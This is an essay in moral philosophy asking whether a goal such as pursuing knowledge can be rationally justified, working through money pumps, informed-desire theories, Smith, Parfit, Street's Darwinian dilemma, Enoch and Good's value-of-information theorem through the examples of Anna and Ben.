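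Earlier money pumps of this kind assumed that people would still trust themselves to choose rationally in the future even after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, criticise that assumption as implausible and offer a pump meant to be more convincing. In the version above, Anna needs to trust her future rationality only at points she could reach without first choosing irrationally.

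Rabinowicz nevertheless doubts that being open to exploitation proves anyone irrational. He suggests that rationality applies to actions one at a time, and Anna's payment makes sense given what she expects to do later. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that the fault lies in her preferences rather than her payment, because their structure prevents her from keeping the lectures for free. Even if Rabinowicz is right, Anna has a motive to revise her preferences, since she would rather spend the money on books.

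Here too, consistency does not determine which preference she should give up, since she could escape the pump by ranking the three plans in any fixed order. Ben already avoids it because he ranks all three below the sofa. A man who would always rather be deceived than know the truth avoids it too.

### Better information

Informed-desire accounts extend Hume's point about mistakes. Their test is what a person would want if she knew more and thought about it vividly, and it applies to fundamental goals as well as to choices of means.

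The philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as she can and at the moments when they matter. Suppose that Anna's father praised her only when she knew the answer, and that her interest in knowing things would fade if she repeatedly and vividly recalled this. Then her goal is irrational by Brandt's test, even if it conflicts with nothing else she wants. If it would survive the process, its origin in her father's praise doesn't count against it.

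Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, builds a similar condition into the idea of having an end. Roughly, a state of affairs is dear to a person if fully picturing it would please her. He has to refine this to deal with bad moods, drugs and habit. A woman who has lived in a cosy flat for years, for example, may feel nothing at the thought of it and still care about living there. If Anna has never really imagined knowing what killed the dinosaurs, and would feel no pleasure if she did, then on Fehige's account she was wrong about her ends.

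Railton asks instead what a fully informed Anna would want her actual, less informed self to want. A fully informed Anna would have nothing left to be curious about, so a test based only on what she wanted for herself might condemn curiosity merely because she had nothing left to learn. Railton's test avoids this problem, since she could still want the actual Anna to want to find things out.

It is doubtful whether anyone could have all the relevant information at once. *Against Utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a 1994 paper in which David Sobel criticised full-information accounts of well-being. One difficulty is that a fully informed Anna would need to know from the inside what a life of study and a life of ease are like, but years of living either life might leave her unable to appreciate the other. If her verdict depends on which life she samples last, it is not clear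 that she can learn anything from it.

Even if we set this aside, these accounts let different people pass the test with different goals. Fully informed Anna may want actual Anna to keep reading, while fully informed Ben may advise actual Ben not to seek more knowledge.

### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Michael Smith denied that they would differ in this way. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would agree about this. He started from Williams's account of deliberation and, as Hills (2008) explains in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, added the task of making one's desires systematically justifiable. Anna, for example, wants to know about dinosaurs, the stars and her own family, and she might find that a general desire to know true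 things makes sense of all three desires. The same kind of reasoning might give Ben a desire he now lacks. Hills objects that rational deliberation need not include this step, and Ben could ask why a tidy set of desires is better than the untidy one he has.

Smith thought that there are normative reasons only if fully rational people would converge in what they want. If perfect reasoning would leave Anna and Ben wanting different things, he cannot say that each has reasons of their own. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith did not adequately justify either the claim that reasons require convergence or his confidence that people would converge.

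Smith's confidence rested partly on history. According to *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, he argued that moral debate has tended to end in agreement, and that this is good evidence that reasonable people can settle their remaining disputes by argument. But the evidence supports him only to the extent that argument produced the agreement, and people also come to agree because they went to the same schools or because one side lost a war. A growing consensus against slavery is also weak evidence that everyone would come to share Anna's curiosity.

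*Convergence Ethics and A Priori* (2005), a philosophy blog post, defends Smith by comparing desires with a priori beliefs, those that do not depend on experience, such as mathematical beliefs. It suggests that if we expect people to agree once their a priori beliefs are fully informed and coherent, we have just as much reason to expect them to agree once their desires are. The usual doubt is that where people end up depends on the values they started with, and I think the comparison does not remove it. When two people reach different answers to a sum, at least one has made a mistake, because they were trying to answer the same question. We cannot assume that Anna and Ben were trying to answer the same question when one ended up preferring the library and the other the sofa.

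Smith's condition is also very demanding. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out that it requires unanimity, which makes Harman's example of the successful criminal a problem for Smith. If even one fully rational person would still want to live by crime, the condition is not met on that question. *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (2024) finds a tension in Smith's position, since he also accepts that parents have special reasons to care for their own children. Two rational parents might agree that each should put their own child first and still want different children to get the last place at a school.

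Smith has since changed his mind. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, says that his original answer was wrong and that we can find a better one by considering what it is to be an agent. He had already tried an argument of this kind in a 2018 lecture, and it bears directly on Anna's goal. It runs roughly as follows in Smith's *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*:

1. An agent is someone who can come to know what the world is like and can act to get what she wants. An ideal agent has and uses both capacities as robustly as possible, whatever the world is like and whatever she wants.
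2. Suppose an ideal agent wanted, for its own sake, to believe that grass is red. Grass is green, so she could not both satisfy this desire and know the colour of grass.
3. If nothing ruled out her acting on such a desire, the two capacities could conflict, and she would not be ideal after all.
4. So an ideal agent must have a stronger desire, also for its own sake, not to interfere with her capacity to know.

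Smith adds that an ideal agent would want to develop and maintain this capacity, because we cannot imagine her doing nothing while she lost it. He then argues that she would also care about other people's capacities, and that there is therefore a reason not to harm them. But the part of his argument about knowledge comes first and contains no moral premise.

If the argument succeeds, Ben should at least want not to damage his ability to find things out, but it is less clear that he should want to know what killed the dinosaurs. The desires Smith derives are mainly protective. The idea that an ideal agent uses her capacity to know at every opportunity comes from his account of what "ideal" means, and Ben can ask why he should measure himself against that. A knife that could cut anything would be ideal in one sense, but a cook whose knife cuts all her vegetables need not find fault with it.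 Smith thinks that an agent who falls short of the ideal is open to criticism from reason itself. But this criticism appeals to Ben's own standards only if having these capacities to some degree commits him to having them to the highest degree, and Smith's argument does not clearly show that it does.

### Deliberating about ends

Anna's cycle may show only that she has not yet worked out what she wants. "Knowing true things" includes having many answers, having good grounds, and understanding, but leaves open how to weigh them. Some philosophers think that much practical reasoning is a matter of settling questions like this. According to Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Aurel Kolnai even claimed that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. David Wiggins held that people deliberating often have only a vague description of what they want, and look for the best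 specification of it that they can put into practice.

Sylvan borrows Henry Richardson's example of a diner who wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only such dish is a salad, and decides that a salad would be very nice. She wants the salad for its own sake, not as a means to eating something light and vegetarian, and she has reasoned her way from a general intention to a more specific one. Anna might decide in the same way that, for her, finding out what killed the dinosaurs means being able to answer a sceptic who knows the evidence. She then has a reason to put the papers first, and if she ranks the other two plans by the same standard, the cycle disappears.

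This kind of reasoning can also show Anna that she was mistaken about her fundamental goal. She might consider several versions of it and find that she wants none of them, and that she is drawn instead to being the person at the party who knows. In that case, knowledge was not her fundamental goal. If she does find a version she wants, she has improved the goal she started with, but she has not given Ben a reason to adopt it.

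David Schmidtz explains how a person can have a reason to adopt a goal that she then pursues for its own sake. A person achieves what he calls a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, by coming to have other ends. For example, someone who wants something to live for may choose a career for that reason and then come to care about the work itself. Anna may have taken up the pursuit of knowledge in this way at eighteen. If so, she had a reason to adopt her goal, although it now serves no further end. The same reason would have supported gardening or chess if she could have come to care about them as much, so it justifies her having some such goal but only weakly justifies her having this one.

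A person may also learn what is worth wanting by trying it. In his doctoral dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), Elijah Millgram argues that we can find out which things are desirable in themselves by attending to pleasure. The pleasure is a sign that something is worth wanting, and need not itself be the thing wanted. Ben might go to a museum to get out of the rain, enjoy working out how a fossil formed, and conclude that he was wrong to think finding things out was only a chore. Millgram also argues that learning what the things one desires are really like can show that one's desires are incompatible and have to be revised.

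How much this helps Anna depends on what Ben's pleasure shows. If it shows only that Ben is the sort of person who will care about fossils, a Humean can accept all of it. If it shows that understanding is worth having whether or not anyone cares, it is evidence for a kind of value that Humeans do not believe in, and they will want to know why pleasure should be a guide to it. Either way, the method may not support Anna, because Ben may try the museum properly several times and be bored.

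### Choosing goals without objective value

Lukas Gloor, who rejects moral realism, has described how people might set their fundamental goals if none is objectively correct. His central idea is a *life goal*, which a person wants for its own sake and pursues strategically. People with a life goal try to keep it in mind, pursue it in every part of their lives, and look for ways to get better at it. Gloor contrasts this with a life plan, which is usually a way of meeting needs such as status or stimulation and is pursued only in some settings.

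By this standard, Anna's goal could be fundamental without being a life goal. She may want to know about dinosaurs for its own sake but never wonder whether the family story about her heroic grandfather is true. Her pursuit of truth would be closer to a life goal if she checked that story too, or learned statistics because she kept misreading the papers.

The requirement to guard against losing the goal seems to conflict with loving truth, since a lover of truth should presumably be open to an argument that she cares about truth too much. Gloor can allow for this openness because he accepts goals specified indirectly, such as aiming at whatever one would decide to aim at after long reflection in good conditions. Anna could aim to answer whichever questions she would find most worth answering after such reflection, without being able to list them now.

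Gloor thinks people choose life goals much as they choose how to spend a weekend. Someone deciding whether to go skiing or stay at home imagines both, and finds that some of his motives favour comfort and others favour adventure. He then redescribes the options until one seems right. If he decides to ski, he sees being cold and tired as a chance to build resilience, and if he stays at home, he sees the cold as a reason to be glad of the fire. Similarly, a person choosing a life goal imagines her future with each goal and asks which of those lives she can commit to. She need not expect the life she picks to be the happiest. Gloor admits that redescribing options so freely helps people to rationalise as well as to keep their resolve.

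This gives an anti-realist an answer to the charge that without objective value every goal is arbitrary, and that Anna might as well have devoted her life to counting blades of grass. A choice is arbitrary in the ordinary sense when nothing favours one option over another, as when a shopper takes one of two identical tins. Anna's choice isn't arbitrary in this sense, because it draws on what she has enjoyed, what she is good at, what else she cares about and what sort of person she can stand to be. She could not come to care about counting grass just by deciding to. Gloor also points out that a question can have several defensible answers and still have wrong ones. For example, there may be more than one good account of what it is to do good impartially, but an account that equated it with sorting pebbles would be wrong.

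The critic may reply that Anna's tastes are themselves arbitrary, since they came from her genes and upbringing, and with different parents she might have loved something else. That makes her goal contingent, but people do not normally think an attachment is arbitrary just because they might not have had it. A father would not have loved his daughter if he had never met her mother, but this gives him no reason to regard her as interchangeable with any other child.

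Objective value would not remove every arbitrary choice either. If studying fossils and studying stars were equally worthwhile, Anna would still have to pick one. Anna can explain why counting grass would be a poor goal *for her*. But the anti-realist must concede that if a man has compared his possible futures and happily settled on counting grass, she cannot say he has overlooked what is really worth doing. Anyone who used "arbitrary" to mean that no such criticism is possible will still think the charge is correct.

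### Someone who does not care about truth

Suppose Ben passes every test so far. He ranks his options consistently, so nobody can drain his money through a series of trades that he prefers at each step. He knows the relevant facts about himself and about dinosaurs. He gave the library a fair trial and found it a chore. He has imagined a life of inquiry and a life of comfort in some detail, and he chose comfort. He would accept a pleasant false belief about his singing voice if it were guaranteed never to harm him.

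Ben is an ordinary man, and many people are probably a little like him. The philosopher Sharon Street has imagined coherent eccentrics, whose fundamental values are consistent and well informed but far stranger than his. Requiring consistency and good information does not rule out Ben's values or theirs, and better deliberation may not change them.

The information test is especially weak against Ben. Anna does not want her life to rest on a mistake, so she has her own reason to care what she would want if she knew more. Ben minds mistakes only when they make him uncomfortable. If we told him that learning enough would turn him into a scholar, he could reply that he should avoid learning that much. That reply might be short-sighted if he would be more comfortable as a scholar, but otherwise it is a sensible conclusion from what he wants.

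## What would realism about value add to the choice of a goal?

Ben is consistent, well informed and happy with his comfort, so his own standards give him no reason to change. A realist about value thinks he may still be mistaken. If knowledge is worth wanting regardless of what anyone actually wants, then Ben is missing something valuable, and Anna can defend her goal without appealing to her temperament.

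### Agony on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he does not care at all about any that will come on a Tuesday. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a slightly painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be his and will hurt as much as on any other day, and he has no superstition about Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would, but he still does not care about what he will feel on later Tuesdays.

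This man could satisfy every axiom of utility theory, since the day something happens can be part of the outcome. Hume could find no false belief behind the man's preference. If no amount of deliberation would make him care, Williams would have to say the man has no reason to choose Wednesday. Parfit thought he was plainly irrational, because the day of the week has no bearing on how much a pain matters.

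Parfit drew a general conclusion in *On What Matters* (2011). Everyone, he argued, has a reason to want to avoid future agony. Theories that trace all reasons to desires imply that a person who would lack the relevant desire even after ideal deliberation has no such reason, so those theories are false. In Parfit's view the reason comes from what agony is like, and reasons for other desires also come from facts about the things desired. If he is right, Anna's wanting to know about the dinosaurs is not what gives her a reason to find out. The reason must lie in something about knowing, and it would then be a reason for Ben too. (The exception is if knowing is worthwhile only for the pleasure it gives, since Ben may get none.)

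Parfit also thought that desire-based theories are "built on sand". Hume's man exercises for his health, and wants health because sickness is painful. On Parfit's view, if the man has no reason to want to avoid pain, wanting to avoid it can't give him a reason to exercise. A Humean can reply that Parfit's justification stops somewhere too, at the badness of agony. Erdur points out in *Moral Realism and the Incompletability of Morality* that we can only point to the most basic values and describe them, which will convince only people who already appreciate them to some extent. Realists are in the same position as everyone else, but they add that a person's justification can stop in the wrong place.

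Sharon Street has defended the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a philosophy blog post written in reply, describes Street's two versions of him. In one, his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he regrets what he arranged on Monday. He is then more like two people fighting over one body than one unreasonable man. In the other, he stays indifferent even during a painful operation, as a Buddhist monk might detach from the pain of hot coals. It is then doubtful that he suffers in the ordinary way, and his choice seems much saner.

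The blog post changes the case to rule out this second defence. Suppose the man must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine would cause the Tuesday suffering and make him believe it was Wednesday, so that he would not detach himself and would feel it in full. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

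Street could still say that such a man is only very strange. But anyone convinced that the man is getting something wrong has some reason to think that fundamental concerns can be mistaken. That conviction is about agony, though, and few people are equally sure that it is a mistake not to care what killed the dinosaurs.

### Can deliberation do without objective reasons?

David Enoch's main argument for normative realism does not rely on convictions about particular cases. He models it on a well-known argument for believing in numbers and in things too small to see, which is that scientists need them to explain what they observe. *An argument for robust metanormative realism* (2003), his doctoral dissertation, accepts that irreducibly normative truths are not needed to explain anything. He thinks they are needed for deliberation, and that this is "just as respectable" a ground for believing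 in them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a project is one that people cannot reasonably opt out of, and something is indispensable to it, then they have good grounds for believing in that thing.
2. People cannot reasonably opt out of deliberating about what to do.
3. Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberation.
4. So people have good grounds for believing that there are such truths.

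The second premise is the easiest to accept. Ben can refuse to think about dinosaurs, but he still has to decide whether to change jobs or visit his mother.

To see the appeal of the third, suppose Anna must choose between a well-paid job and a doctorate in palaeontology. She is trying to find out which choice makes more sense, and she worries about getting it wrong. She is not predicting what she will do or picking at random, as she might between two identical tins. Enoch thinks her attitude presupposes an answer that her choice does not create. If she became convinced there was no such answer, she would have no reason to keep deliberating.

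A constructivist will agree that Anna needs an answer she can get wrong, but deny that it must be independent of all her attitudes. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, describes a view on which a person has a reason if she would judge that she had it in reflective equilibrium, meaning once her value judgements fit with each other and with the facts. Anna could easily be wrong today about what she would judge then. Enoch responds that a person deliberating asks what to do, not what she would think after reflection, and treats her own attitudes as one consideration among others. This may be true of Anna, but it is less obviously true of Gloor's skier, who imagines two weekends until he finds one he can commit to and does not seem to assume that either was correct all along.

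The first premise has drawn more criticism. Even if people cannot deliberate without assuming that there are normative truths, the assumption could be false, whereas if electrons are part of the true explanation of lightning, then there are electrons. A climber may be unable to jump a crevasse unless she believes she will make it, but her need for the belief is no evidence that she will. Enoch can ask in return why anyone should trust inferences to the best explanation. His own answer is that explaining things, like deliberating, is a project we cannot reasonably opt out of, and he challenges critics to say why the two should be treated differently. Worsnip argues in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability* that the analogy fails.

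Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to repair Enoch's argument by replacing deliberation with inquiry. She argues that creatures like us have to believe in irreducibly normative facts in order to inquire successfully, and that this justifies the belief. Her version avoids Enoch's account of justification, which she considers too pragmatic, and Anna can't easily dismiss it, because she already spends her evenings inquiring. But it doesn't show that anyone should be an inquirer. Enoch's argument also leaves the choice of goal open. If it succeeds, there is a truth about whether Anna should take the job or the doctorate, but she still has to find out what it is.

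### Street's coherent eccentrics

Realists often object to Humean views by pointing to people whose fundamental values are monstrous but coherent. The standard example is Allan Gibbard's ideally coherent Caligula. He wants above all to make others suffer, he knows all the ordinary facts, and no amount of reflection would lead him to want anything else. If reasons depend on what a person values, he has conclusive reason to torture people.

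Street accepts this, but adds that such a man would be very unlike any human being we know, and probably unlike the real emperor, whose values are unlikely to have been so coherent. Even if he has a reason to torture people, the rest of us have no reason to approve, and we can condemn him and lock him up. But Street gives up the claim that he is mistaken about what he has reason to do. Many people cannot accept this, though it is hard to say how much protection that claim would provide, since telling Caligula he was objectively mistaken would not stop him.

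Street also uses the eccentrics against realism. Besides Caligula, she imagines a man who cares only about counting blades of grass and another who cares only about clasping his hands. Each has reflected perfectly and finds his own values obviously right. If there is a truth about value independent of what any of them values, most of them have missed it. She compares us to people who hold one ticket in an enormous lottery and assume they have won.

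The realist can answer that we know every lottery ticket has the same chance because we know how the draw works. We have no comparable reason to treat every possible set of values as equally likely to be correct. Someone who is sure that torturing people for fun is bad need not consider Caligula's values as likely to be correct as her own. The lottery comparison is still uncomfortable, because she uses her values to set the odds, and Caligula could do the same with his.

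### Could natural selection have led people to the truth about value?

Street's Darwinian dilemma is the same worry stated in terms of how people came by their values. A creature that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants, so it is no surprise that people almost everywhere value their own survival, favour their children and think they should repay help. On Street's account, people inherit simple tendencies rather than a finished moral code. Selection worked on tendencies like a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it, and these shaped the judgements people made once they had language and could reflect. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs they have not fathered, we would probably think very differently about infanticide.

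A realist must then say whether these evolutionary pressures were related to the independent truth about value. If they were not, Street argues, most of our value judgements are probably wrong. Arriving at the truth would be an extraordinary coincidence, like setting out for Bermuda, letting the wind and tides steer, and getting there. Street argues that reflection would not solve the problem, because we test some value judgements against others, and those would be unreliable too.

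Alternatively, selection may have favoured ancestors who could grasp truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is bad science. Noticing a fire helps an animal survive because fire can burn it. An irreducibly normative truth cannot physically harm an animal, so it is unclear how noticing one would help. Her rival explanation is that parents who felt they ought to care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. This explanation is simpler, and it also accounts for tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. The tracking account cannot explain those tendencies by saying that the judgements behind them are true.

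Street concludes that valuing came before value. Creatures began to value things because doing so helped them survive, and what is valuable depends on the attitudes they ended up with. On that view, the match between what people value and what is valuable does not depend on luck. The dilemma shows that if objective values exist, we need some explanation of how we could know about them, but it does not show that there are no such values.

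Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that realists owe such an explanation. His explanation is roughly that survival is at least somewhat good, so when selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing what helped them survive, it also pushed them towards some true beliefs about value, without anyone having to detect those truths. This assumes a value judgement in order to defend value judgements. Realists say that demanding a completely independent check would undermine every kind of belief. Even checking our eyesight requires looking at something. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, which defends Street, reports Vavova's argument that evolutionary debunking works only if it leads to scepticism about everything. Street thinks factual beliefs are different, because we can explain why true beliefs about fires and predators would have helped our ancestors,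 so we need not regard most of our factual beliefs as unreliable.

Other realists question different steps. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that Street's objections to the tracking account fail. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's realism needs no tracking relation and so avoids her dilemma, but faces another version of it. A realist might also say that people grasp truths about value, as they do astrophysics, with abilities that evolved for something else. Street replies that such a specialised ability is unlikely to be an accident, and that if it grew out of a more basic grasp of value, realists still have to explain where that grasp came from.

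Street also applies her argument to pain, where realism is most tempting. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. Suppose another drug made one of them enjoy it. If the sensation still counts as pain, Street finds it implausible that he has a reason to stop it. If it counts as pain only when he minds it, then its badness depends partly on his attitude. Parfit could accept that agony involves minding the sensation and still say that agony is bad whatever a person *judges* about it. The man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays does mind the pain when it comes, and Parfit claims that he has a reason to care about it in advance.

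Anna's goal is harder to defend against this kind of debunking than a concern for survival. Curiosity about food, weather and neighbours presumably helped our ancestors, and an interest in dinosaurs may be the same curiosity directed at something useless. Street points out that grasping a truth does not always help a creature. For most animals, an ability to detect the lowest-frequency electromagnetic waves would use energy and bring no benefit. If survival is good, as Enoch assumes, then useful knowledge is good as a means, but his explanation would need a further assumption to cover Anna's goal, which treats knowledge as worth having for its own sake.

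### The argument from queerness

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that objective values are too strange to believe in. The metaphysical part of this "argument from queerness" is that such values would be unlike anything else in the universe, because simply recognising one would tell a person what to do and give her an overriding motive to do it. The epistemological part is that people would need a special faculty to recognise them, unlike their ordinary ways of finding things out.

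Maxwell (1999), in *Are there Objective Values?*, is a realist, but he raises similar objections before replying to them. He asks whether value is supposed to be an invisible fluid that soaks into valuable things, which a chemist might one day collect in a flask. He also asks why, if someone did find such a substance, anybody should want the things that contained it.

Naturalist realists avoid the strangeness by identifying value with ordinary facts, but they must then explain why those facts should matter to someone indifferent to them. Non-naturalists usually deny that value is a substance or force, and some argue that numbers, or reasons for belief, would be just as strange. They can also deny that recognising a value must motivate anyone. A person might know that something was worth pursuing and feel no inclination to pursue it. This removes the oddest feature of Mackie's objective values,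 but makes it less clear what difference such values would make to anyone's life.

### What would realism change in practice?

Maxwell argues that realism would allow people to learn about value. Many of J. S. Bach's contemporaries thought his music was dry and intellectual. In Maxwell's view, people who now hear compassion and joy in it have discovered something about its worth, even though they don't know more value-neutral facts about it. If relativism were true, only their preferences would have changed. Maxwell also thinks realism should make people less dogmatic, because anyone who believes in an independent truth about value should expect to have got some of it wrong.

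Relativists and constructivists can allow for more error than he suggests, but realism does change what Anna should make of her disagreement with Ben. Suppose Ben has tried the museum, thought carefully and concluded that finding things out is a chore. A relativist can treat this as a fact about Ben, but a realist has to consider whether it is evidence that knowledge is worth less than Anna supposes. So realism could give Anna a reason to be *less* confident in her goal.

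Suppose Ben becomes convinced that knowledge is objectively worth pursuing, and still does not care. Some realists would say he cannot have fully understood it, because anyone who really saw the value of knowledge would feel drawn to it. They need to explain how understanding could create a motive in someone who had none. Others would say he has understood everything and is failing to respond to a reason. If he also believes he has most reason to study and makes no attempt to, he is structurally irrational, but he could fix that without feeling any curiosity.

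Anna can try the same thought experiment. Suppose she learns that counting blades of grass is the most valuable activity and that knowledge is worth nothing for its own sake. She might dutifully take up counting, or she might keep reading about dinosaurs and decide that objective value matters less to her than she had thought. If she would keep reading, her commitment to knowledge never depended on knowledge being objectively valuable, though the justification for that commitment might.

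Gloor has written a dialogue about someone who would start counting. Bob has built a superintelligent AI to help him do good. The AI offers to work out what he would value after long reflection, but he refuses because that would only be his preference, and he wants what is good in an irreducibly normative sense. The AI says it can find no meaning in this idea, and estimates a 0.2% chance that it is wrong in a way that would matter to a fully informed Bob. Bob is delighted that the chance is so high and asks the AI to devote all its efforts to that possibility.

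The arithmetic depends on what Bob cares about in the other 99.8% of cases, where there is no objective value. Suppose a plan aimed at objective value would achieve 100 units of good if objective value exists and nothing otherwise. A plan aimed at his ordinary concerns would achieve nothing if objective value exists and 10 units, by the standard of those concerns, if it does not. If we put both kinds of good on one scale, which is questionable, the first plan has an expected value of 0.002 × 100 = 0.2 and the second 0.998 × 10 = 9.98. The first plan would be better only if it could achieve more than 4,990 units. But Bob says he does not care what happens if there is no objective value. This reduces the 10 to 0, so the first plan is better however small the chance that objective value exists.

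The AI warns Bob that the result might look absurd, because it might end up spending most of its resources on maximising entropy or some strange measure of complexity. Bob is confident that goodness has nothing to do with entropy, and suggests that it must be connected to the wellbeing of sentient creatures. He then realises that he is using his own judgement about what is good, which he had been trying to avoid.

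Gloor intends the dialogue as a reason not to stake everything on irreducible normativity, a policy he calls metaethical fanaticism. The dialogue is less effective against realism itself, because a realist like Parfit begins with judgements he is confident about, such as that agony is bad, and would not ask anyone to ignore them while searching for the good. Gloor also stipulates that the AI cannot make sense of Bob's idea. But the dialogue does show that believing something is objectively valuable is not enough to choose a goal. Anna also needs some view about which things are valuable.

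### From realism to a particular goal

Many philosophers believe in objective moral truths. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 26% moral anti-realism. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 took part, though not all of them answered every question. The survey did not define "moral realism", so some respondents may have had the looser sense in mind. Sepielli, reviewing Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously*, suggested that non-naturalist realism might even be the majority view among philosophers who work on normative questions. The arguments for realism have to be judged separately from how many philosophers accept it.

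Even if every philosopher in the survey had been a moral realist, nothing would follow about Anna's goal. Consider this argument:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes are.
2. So everyone has a reason to pursue knowledge for its own sake.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premise does not mention knowledge. Normative realism does not supply the missing premise either. Someone could agree with Parfit about agony and think that only pleasure and the absence of pain are good for their own sake. She would still be a realist, but she would tell Anna to read about dinosaurs only as long as it brought Anna or someone else pleasure or spared them pain. Realists have disagreed about whether knowledge is good in itself. W. D. Ross counted it among the things that are, while G. E. Moore thought it had little or no value on its own.

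To reach the conclusion, a realist has to add that knowing true things has final value, and that this value gives people a reason to pursue it. The second claim isn't trivial, because a symphony may be valuable for its own sake without everyone having a reason to compose one. Similarly, Ben might agree that it is good that somebody knows what killed the dinosaurs, but happily leave that to Anna. To recommend knowledge to Ben as a fundamental goal, the realist must say that Ben has a reason to want it for himself and not just to admire it in others.

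Even then, the reason might be weak. Knowledge could be good for its own sake but matter less than nearly everything else. If Anna could spend her evenings relieving serious suffering with little sacrifice, the true morality might require her to do that and put off studying dinosaurs until she retires. It might also forbid some methods of inquiry, such as experiments on people without their consent. A person who adopts moral realism hoping that it will support her love of truth might learn that she ought to spend less time pursuing knowledge.

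## Can the pursuit of knowledge be justified by whatever else a person wants?

Anna can argue that Ben has a reason to pursue knowledge without claiming that knowledge is valuable in itself. Ben wants to be comfortable, so he needs to know which chairs are soft, which trains are late and what his savings will buy. If everyone needs true beliefs to get what they want, then everyone has a reason to seek them, even people who dislike doing so.

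### Kornblith's toasters

The American philosopher Hilary Kornblith (1993) developed this thought into an argument in *Epistemic Normativity*. He wanted to explain why anyone should care whether their beliefs meet the standards of good reasoning. He thought people were too varied for the explanation to be a goal they all share, such as science or the control of nature, and pointed out that some people sincerely dislike technology. So he looked for a reason that would apply to anyone who valued anything at all.

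His opponent, Stephen Stich, saw no value in truth as such. He proposed that people judge their ways of forming beliefs by how well these lead to whatever they value for its own sake, such as health, happiness or the welfare of their children.

Kornblith replies with a choice between two toasters. To choose well, a buyer has to work out what would follow from buying each one, decide how much she values those results, and do some arithmetic. Now suppose she cares only about happiness and forms whatever beliefs make her happiest. She will believe what it is pleasantest to believe about the toasters, about her own wants and about the sum. She will not find out which toaster would actually make her happier. Kornblith concludes that anyone who wants to act in ways that further what they care about has a practical reason to favour ways of thinking that reach the truth. (They also need to reach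 it in time, so he allows that a perfectly accurate method would be of little use if it were too slow.)

The argument applies even to Street's coherent eccentrics. The man who counts blades of grass needs to remember where he left off, and a man who would always rather be deceived still has to find out who is likely to deceive him.

Kornblith assumes, however, that a mind geared to happiness would hold mostly false beliefs. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, sees no reason to grant this. False beliefs about oncoming cars, steep drops and toasters seldom help anyone, so a mind that served its owner's interests would get those things right. It might still hold convenient false beliefs about politics, religion or its owner's popularity. Kornblith has shown that Ben has a reason to want true beliefs, but not that Ben has more reason to want them on every subject than to want this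 mixture. McGrath compares this gap to the challenge from Glaucon, who asks in Plato's *Republic* why anyone should be moral. Glaucon could admit that morality has advantages and still think that immorality has more.

Whether anyone could manage the mixture is partly a question for psychology. Ben would need to keep his convenient errors out of the decisions where they could hurt him, and he can't check each belief for convenience without noticing which ones are false. *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference* (Müller and Díaz, 2025) reports an argument by Mark Schroeder that no error is entirely safe. Suppose Mary wants new shoes. If she is wrong about how many moons Jupiter has, that might lead her into another mistake, and so on, until she has trouble getting the shoes. This is possible but very unlikely, since people with mistaken beliefs about the planets regularly buy shoes without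 trouble. Mary should not spend an evening learning about Jupiter's moons if the only reason to do so is that it makes this trouble slightly less likely.

### Good's theorem

The British statistician I. J. Good gave a more exact way to say how much a truth is worth to someone, and when it is worth nothing, in a three-page note of 1967. According to Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about betting on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride him, and another given that fact plus everything else we know about the race. On the theory of probability Ayer was attacking, each figure is correct relative to its own evidence. Ayer asked why, in that case, we should prefer to base our bets on the second.

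Good's answer applies to anyone who maximises expected utility. He proved that if such a person can get some information for free before choosing, her expected utility from getting it and then choosing is never lower than her expected utility from choosing straight away:

> E[ max over acts of E(U given the signal) ] ≥ max over acts of E(U)

Here U is the utility of the outcome, E is the expected value, and the signal is whatever she learns. On the right, she picks one act using what she already believes. On the left, she waits for the signal, picks the act that is then best, and averages over the signals she might get.

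Others had found the same result earlier. In *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a two-page note published decades after his death in 1930, Frank Ramsey proved that free knowledge is worth having in expectation. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published closely related arguments in 1931, and L. J. Savage independently proved the result in 1954.

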